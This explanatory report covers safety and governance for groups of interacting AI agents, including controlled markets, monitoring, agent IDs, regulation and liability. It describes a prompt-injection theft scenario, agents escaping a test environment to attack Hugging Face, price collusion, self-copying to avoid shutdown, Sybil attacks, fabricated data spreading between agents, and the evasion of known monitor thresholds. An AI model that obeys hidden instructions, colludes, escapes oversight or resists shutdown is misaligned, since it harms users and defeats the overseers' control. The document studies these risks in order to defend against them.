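Pierucci and colleagues propose "agentic microphysics", a research programme that explains group outcomes through local interactions in which one agent's output becomes another's input. Researchers would first name a group risk, then specify local rules that might cause it and simulate them to see whether they do. They would use the same simulation to test remedies, and finally compare the results with real systems. This comparison is essential because a simulation can show that certain rules are enough to produce an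 outcome, but not that they produced it in practice.

Local details mattered in their simulated news feed, where agents chose almost entirely from the first few of 48 items. A visible like made an item near the top more popular, but further likes had no consistent effect, and items near the bottom got almost no attention regardless of likes. An observer who saw all the agents choose the same stories might attribute the agreement to imitation, but the order of the feed explained most of it.

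### A map of failures and a gap in testing

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, sorts group failures by the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate when others would prefer they didn't, as sellers do when they keep prices high. The paper also lists seven risk factors, most of which appear in the cases above.

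| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Agents that passed OpenAI's test could not tell the rest |
| Network effects | Connections between agents change how behaviour spreads | Rival conventions survive in tight clusters |
| Selection pressures | Some behaviour spreads because it succeeds | Firms in the Production Web automate to keep up |
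| Destabilising dynamics | Reactions amplify one another | Prices fall faster as buyers leave |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make or believe promises | Rival states can't safely stand down |
| Emergent agency | A group develops goals or abilities that its members lack | Agents on the July board divided up a large attack |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new openings for attackers | A few committed agents overturn a convention |

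Researchers can use the scheme to decide what to look for, but not to determine whether a failure would survive a change of agents. Two groups could collude, one because any seller would and the other because of a single model's tendencies, and only a replacement test would distinguish them.

Existing safety benchmarks offer limited help. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 of them and treated multi-agent risks as one of ten categories. They warn that counting the risks a benchmark covers often overstates how thoroughly it tests them. They also compared 12 models on four benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and misaligned goals, but not multi-agent risks. Agreement among the four rankings of the models was only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. If results on one single-agent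 benchmark are such a poor guide to results on another, they are unlikely to be a good guide to how a group of agents will behave.

Tests of single agents can also make a group look worse than it is. When Piatti and colleagues tested models individually, none chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time. Yet groups of GPT-4o agents, which could discuss their catches, sustained their shared resource for the full year in more than half of the runs.

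## Proposals to govern interacting agents as a group

If tests of single agents don't reliably predict what a group will do, some safeguards have to apply to the group. Researchers at Google DeepMind, an AI company, propose controlled markets in which agents trade under rules that penalize harm. A report for the Australian government sorts groups of agents by who has authority over them and identifies what each authority can do. Much of what they recommend is still only a proposal or has been tried only in small trials.

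### A controlled market for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could arise from a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another. Most safety research instead assumes that AGI will arrive as a single system that its developer can test before release. In a network, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trend, together producing a financial report none could write alone. Businesses have a reason to build such networks because a cheap specialist is often good enough. A network's combined abilities might become general without anyone noticing.

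When the paper was written, most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. Single models have improved greatly since then, which makes the paper's forecast less compelling. The proposal doesn't depend on that forecast, though, because powerful general agents would also trade and compete with one another.

The design builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which calls a separate market for agents a "sandbox economy" and describes its boundary as either closed or permeable. A closed market is safer, but its agents can't do anything useful in the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues therefore prefer a permeable one that monitors and controls every channel to the outside. Each agent has an unforgeable identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The agent registers a role, such as data analyst, and gets only the tools and data it needs for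 that role. A tamper-proof record stores what every agent does.

Fees discourage behaviour that harms the group. An agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because it makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Another option is a tiny tax on every interaction. In Anthropic's experiment with a crowded job system, a tax of a hundredth of a cent per request would have cost $240 for the 2.4 million requests, or about $2 for each of the 117 that the system accepted. Agents that made only necessary requests would have paid almost nothing. The tax would work only if agents, or the owners who pay their bills, responded to such small costs.

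Circuit breakers build on the trading pause that ended the fall in the Flash Crash. Software monitors the market for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking an unusual share of computing power. The market can then raise fees, slow particular agents or, in the worst case, pause all non-essential activity until overseers understand the problem. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the thresholds secret, because agents could learn to stay just below known ones. Overseers would also map which agents work together, to spot any tight cluster whose joint abilities were growing quickly.

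### Following a theft through the layers

The design has four layers of defence, which a hypothetical theft can illustrate. A hospital's purchasing agent hires a research agent to compare suppliers of surgical gloves, and gives it the confidential prices the hospital now pays. One supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction, planted by an attacker, to send those prices to an outside address.

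| Layer | Defence against the theft | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | A filter removes the hidden instruction, or a gateway blocks the outgoing message | The attacker disguises the instruction and the prices as ordinary text |
| Safety of each agent | The research agent had to pass tests of its resistance to malicious instructions | The attacker uses a trick that the tests did not include |
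| Monitoring and oversight | Software notices several agents contacting the same address, and investigators trace the cause | The prices have already gone |
| Regulation | The research agent's owner is liable, and an insurer raises the owner's premium | The owner is in a country that doesn't enforce the claim |

The market can also use a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, to pay the research agent only if an AI judge confirms that the agent kept to the terms. The agent's owner may have to leave a deposit, which goes to the hospital or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently.

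The deposit would have to be large to deter a dishonest owner. Suppose the owner can sell the prices for $1,000 and overseers catch one theft in five. The owner expects to profit if the deposit is less than $5,000, since 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000. Such a large deposit might also keep small, honest businesses out of the market.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the layers give strong protection only if they fail for different reasons. If the filter, the gateway and the judge all run on the same model, a disguise that works on one will probably work on the others.

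The design is weaker against harm that no single agent commits. Suppose five glove suppliers' agents learn to keep prices high by punishing price cuts, as Calvano's programs did. Each agent has a valid identifier, keeps to its role and delivers its gloves. The AI judge approves every contract, and since no agent was malicious or negligent, nobody loses a deposit. Monitoring the whole market might reveal the pattern. Tomašev and colleagues call for safeguards against this danger, but don't say what would bring the prices down.

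### Identifiers, separate channels and ways to undo mistakes

Other designs for governing groups also need tools to identify agents and limit their interactions. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare these tools to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer in ways that driver training alone can't.

Each running copy of an agent would have its own ID, because two copies of the same model can have different users and behave differently. The ID could link to certificates that describe the agent's tools and safeguards. If an agent divided a harmful task among several helpers, investigators could use the helpers' IDs to trace the task back to that agent.

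Separate channels would keep agents' traffic apart from people's. If a malicious instruction began to spread between agents, a travel website could close the agents' channel while people continued to book flights. Rollbacks would reverse actions such as mistaken payments, but they can't undo a physical injury, and users may supervise their agents less carefully if they expect someone else to fix the mistakes.

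Certificates can do harm if the issuer doesn't properly check who gets them. Chan and colleagues cite Edelman's finding that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. TRUSTe often did not make the checks it claimed to make, so its certificate may have appealed most to websites that needed to look better than they were. A market that let certified agents charge more, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, would give dishonest owners of agents the same incentive to seek certificates.

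### Narrow agents or overlapping authorities

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report focuses on which controls an organisation can implement. It makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything.

| Who governs the agents | Example | A failure that can occur | Who can act |
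|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | A company's coding agents | An agent stops, but the helpers it created keep running | The organisation |
| Several organisations under agreed rules | Rival sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | Agents collude or exhaust a shared resource | Each organisation and whoever runs the marketplace |
| No common authority | General-purpose agents on the open internet | One agent poses as many | No organisation alone |

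An organisation that sends an agent onto the open internet can tightly limit what it can do. A shop's customer-service agent, for example, might only be able to give standard answers and help people choose from a catalogue. It follows fixed procedures, has few tools and treats every visitor as potentially hostile, so even someone who fools it can't do much damage. But it lacks much of the flexibility that makes general-purpose agents useful. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026 and found that those with customer-facing agents mostly kept them within tight limits, and that few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another.

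The alternative is to let general-purpose agents take part in "polycentric governance", in which several independent authorities operate in the same domain. An agent might get its identity from one body, check a stranger's reputation with another and use tools that a third has approved. Participation is voluntary, so the agent will still meet strangers that no authority can vouch for.

An agent could also cheat a reputation system through a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many. Suppose an agent has 40 real customers and only 10 are satisfied, an approval rate of 25%. It creates 200 fake customers that all report being satisfied, which raises the rate to 210 out of 240, or 88%. If every identity were tied to a verified owner and each owner had one vote, the fake customers would together count as one vote, and the rate would be 11 out of 41, or 27%.

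According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or about 88 agents per owner. Similar tactics could deceive people as well as agents. *AI swarms could fake public consensus*, from City St George's, University of London, describes researchers' warning that fleets of AI personas could make it look as if the public agreed on something.

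Reid and colleagues describe several failures that would be harder to correct. Successful agents could use their money or reputation to gain more of both, until they had too much influence over the systems that other agents relied on. Agents could gradually develop a shorthand that people can't read. An agent could copy itself, find its own computing power and avoid being shut down. An organisation can limit the number of agents it runs and how much they spend, but it can't limit agents run by others.

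Much of the shared infrastructure for polycentric governance does not exist yet. Agents have no widely trusted identity service. Reid and colleagues compare the service they need to Let's Encrypt, a free service whose certificates let browsers check that they have reached the right website. There is also no way to pause agents across many platforms at once, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator who tried. Until this changes, locking down an agent seems the safer choice, although it mainly protects the organisation that does it.

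### Testing the agents together

Reid and colleagues argue that organisations should test the assembled system, because agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. *Institutional AI* argues that aligned agents can drift into collusion that audits of single agents can't detect.

Testing one agent alone can miss how errors spread through a group. In 2025, this happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Claude created an empty file with a suitable name. Agents that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. A test of o3 alone might have shown that it made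 things up, but not that an empty file would lead other agents to believe the list existed. Having models from different companies in the group did not prevent the error from spreading.

Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in an isolated environment, then gradually adding agents and making the conditions more realistic. Testers should also introduce faults, such as a corrupted file or a missing agent, to see whether the group contains the damage or amplifies it. Companies that share a marketplace need to test their agents together, because none of them can inspect the others' agents.

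Such tests can cover only a small part of what might happen. If any of three models could fill each of ten roles, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible groups, and testing each one 20 times would take nearly 1.2 million runs. Testers would have to choose which groups to try, and the fishing experiments showed how much replacing a single agent can matter. On the open internet, test results can also go out of date as other agents change.

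### Private regulators with public targets

Governments may lack the staff and expertise to oversee all these agents themselves. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. A government might require, for instance, that fraud by shopping agents stay below a certain rate. AI companies would buy regulation from one of several licensed regulators, which would compete on matters such as price and method, but not on how far they met the government's target. Tomašev and colleagues include this idea in their fourth layer.

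Regulatory markets, which Critch endorses, could have both properties of a robust agent-agnostic process. If one regulator closed, its customers could move to another, and revoking the licences of regulators that missed the target would act as a control loop.

The loop would work well for frequent, visible harms such as fraud, but poorly for rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a disaster each year is 1% under a strict regulator and 5% under a lenient one. After five years, the lenient regulator would still have a 77% chance of a clean record (0.95⁵), compared with 95% for the strict one (0.99⁵). Companies would prefer the lenient regulator if it was cheaper, and the government might see no reason to object. To detect the difference, the government would have to inspect the regulators' methods as well as their results, which requires some of the expertise it lacked to begin with.

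*Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, acknowledges that the approach will not suit all circumstances. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on the proposal and predicts that competing private bodies will discover new ways of using AI to govern AI. Using AI this way could make oversight cheaper, but it would also make regulators depend on the technology they oversee.

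### Agents and countries outside the rules

Anyone can run an agent on a private computer and ignore the market's rules. Defenders of shared infrastructure reply that such an agent would still need to deal with those who follow the rules. Chan and colleagues point out that browsers already warn people about websites without a secure connection. If banks, shops and other agents refused to deal with an agent that had no ID, it would find it harder to spend money or make agreements.

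This would work less well against agents that don't need anyone's consent. OpenAI's agents could leave messages on a public wiki without a contract or a good reputation. Agents might also escape from a controlled market, as some did from OpenAI's test environment before attacking Hugging Face. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a highly capable system might manipulate or overwhelm the people who check what leaves the market.

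Countries could also compete for business by dropping the deposits, tests and fees, as some do in one version of the Production Web. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements that set minimum standards and leave no safe havens. *Regulatory Markets* is more optimistic and argues that private regulators need not coordinate globally. A large country could help by applying its rules to every agent that serves its residents, wherever the owner is based. Sellers would then have to comply or give up those customers.

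Reid and colleagues offer a hopeful comparison with aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators, but it is routine because both countries follow a shared framework. But planes are easier to regulate because they have to land somewhere, while an agent can reach customers in a country where neither its owner nor the computers it runs on are located.

### Paying for harm when no agent is at fault

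Investigators may struggle to explain a group's failure because records are incomplete or because they can't find the decisive step in a long chain of actions. Better records help with both problems. Reid and colleagues describe a third case, in which many reasonable actions combine to cause harm and no single step is decisive. Responsibility then belongs to the participating agents together, so organisations should decide in advance who will answer for the system.

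Tomašev and colleagues compare governing agents as a group to company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity instead of blaming individual employees. But unlike a firm, a group of agents from five firms may have no bank account and no managers who can change how it works.

Suppose five firms' agents together cause a customer to lose $100,000, although each acted reasonably. A court could make each firm pay $20,000, which would compensate the customer but might not prevent the next loss. If one firm could have prevented the loss by spending $30,000, it would have saved only $20,000, so it had no financial reason to do so. A market operator liable for the full $100,000 would have had a reason to spend the money. It could also change the rules for all five agents, which none of the firms could do alone.

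Insurance could pay victims without a long search for fault, and insurers could refuse to cover badly controlled agents. To set fair premiums, though, insurers need to know how often agents fail. Reid and colleagues report that such data are scarce because companies fear for their reputations.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, considers injuries caused by autonomous agents. It argues that excusing developers who say they could not have foreseen the exact chain of events would misplace responsibility. This argument is most useful against a developer who ignored a known type of danger. It is less clear how the argument would apply to five firms that had each taken reasonable care.

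### The power of those who monitor

Someone who can identify every agent, read its records and suspend it has considerable power. Tomašev and colleagues accept that powerful people, or a group of agents, could take control of the market's central systems and use them against others. Secret thresholds add to the risk because an owner who doesn't know which rule an agent broke can't easily challenge its suspension. Chan and colleagues also warn that linking agents to people could discourage whistleblowers.

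Defenders suggest dividing this power. Several independent bodies could oversee the market, and limits on computing power could stop any one group of agents from dominating it. A trusted intermediary could hold owners' names and reveal them only when necessary, such as for a legal case. Courts or auditors could inspect secret thresholds without publishing them. These measures would reduce the danger, but Tomašev and colleagues leave open how to keep the overseers honest.

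People may also fail to use the power they have. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face a constant stream of requests start approving them automatically. They suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and secretly adding known errors to see how many they catch.

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, makes the simpler proposal of outlawing large swarms of agents. Davenport thinks people can keep track of a small group, perhaps fewer than ten, but not of the 10,000 or so that OpenAI used to solve a long-standing mathematics problem. Even ten may be too many for one person to check. If each takes 100 actions an hour, they take 8,000 in an eight-hour day, and a person who spends two minutes on each action can check 240, or 3%. A ban on large groups would also lose their benefits, and it would not stop two pricing programs from colluding. Reid and colleagues would instead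 have people review only risky or irreversible actions, although this depends on software to recognise them.

### Laws and official guidance in late 2026

Several existing rules affect groups of agents, but they mostly regulate individual companies or one kind of conduct. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to each provider separately, so they don't establish who should test agents from five companies together. Article 50(1) of the Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent IDs could help companies meet this duty, but the duty doesn't protect other agents. The pricing laws in California and New York don't cover most group behaviour.

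Official guidance covers more of the practical measures but is not legally binding. For guidance on single agents, Reid and colleagues recommend Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), by Australia's signals intelligence agency and its Five Eyes partners. But they also draw on Singapore's framework for measures that matter in groups, such as labelling data with its origin as it passes between agents.

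AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires companies that adopt it to log the whole chain of agents' actions. Such a log would help investigators trace the theft of the hospital's prices, but a court would still have to decide what to do about five suppliers whose agents had each behaved reasonably.

### Whether to align the agents first

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, call for as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in aligning each family of models. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a catch, so more captains may ignore the next warning. Bariach and Law argue that aligned agents will face the same disadvantage as the captains who turned back when they compete with agents that have other values, and without the fines, laws and reputations that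 restrain people. They don't propose to replace single-model alignment, which they call essential and unsolved.

Others would put single-model alignment first. In an online debate about swarms, one commenter argued that the attack on Hugging Face could be explained without group dynamics, because each agent cared more about its goal than about avoiding damage. Agents that refused to break into other companies' systems would not have joined the attack, however many messages they read. Vaid's experiments give this view some support, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An agent also keeps its alignment when it leaves a market and the market's rules no longer apply. And a developer can retrain its own model without waiting for other companies or governments to agree.

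But this may not be enough, because other models in the same experiments cheated much more often once they had seen an example. A developer whose own model resisted bad examples could not control other companies' models. If those models earned more by ignoring warnings, users might switch to them, as the simulated users did in the experiment by Willis and colleagues. A fine or a lost deposit could remove that advantage, but only if someone had the authority to impose it on every boat.
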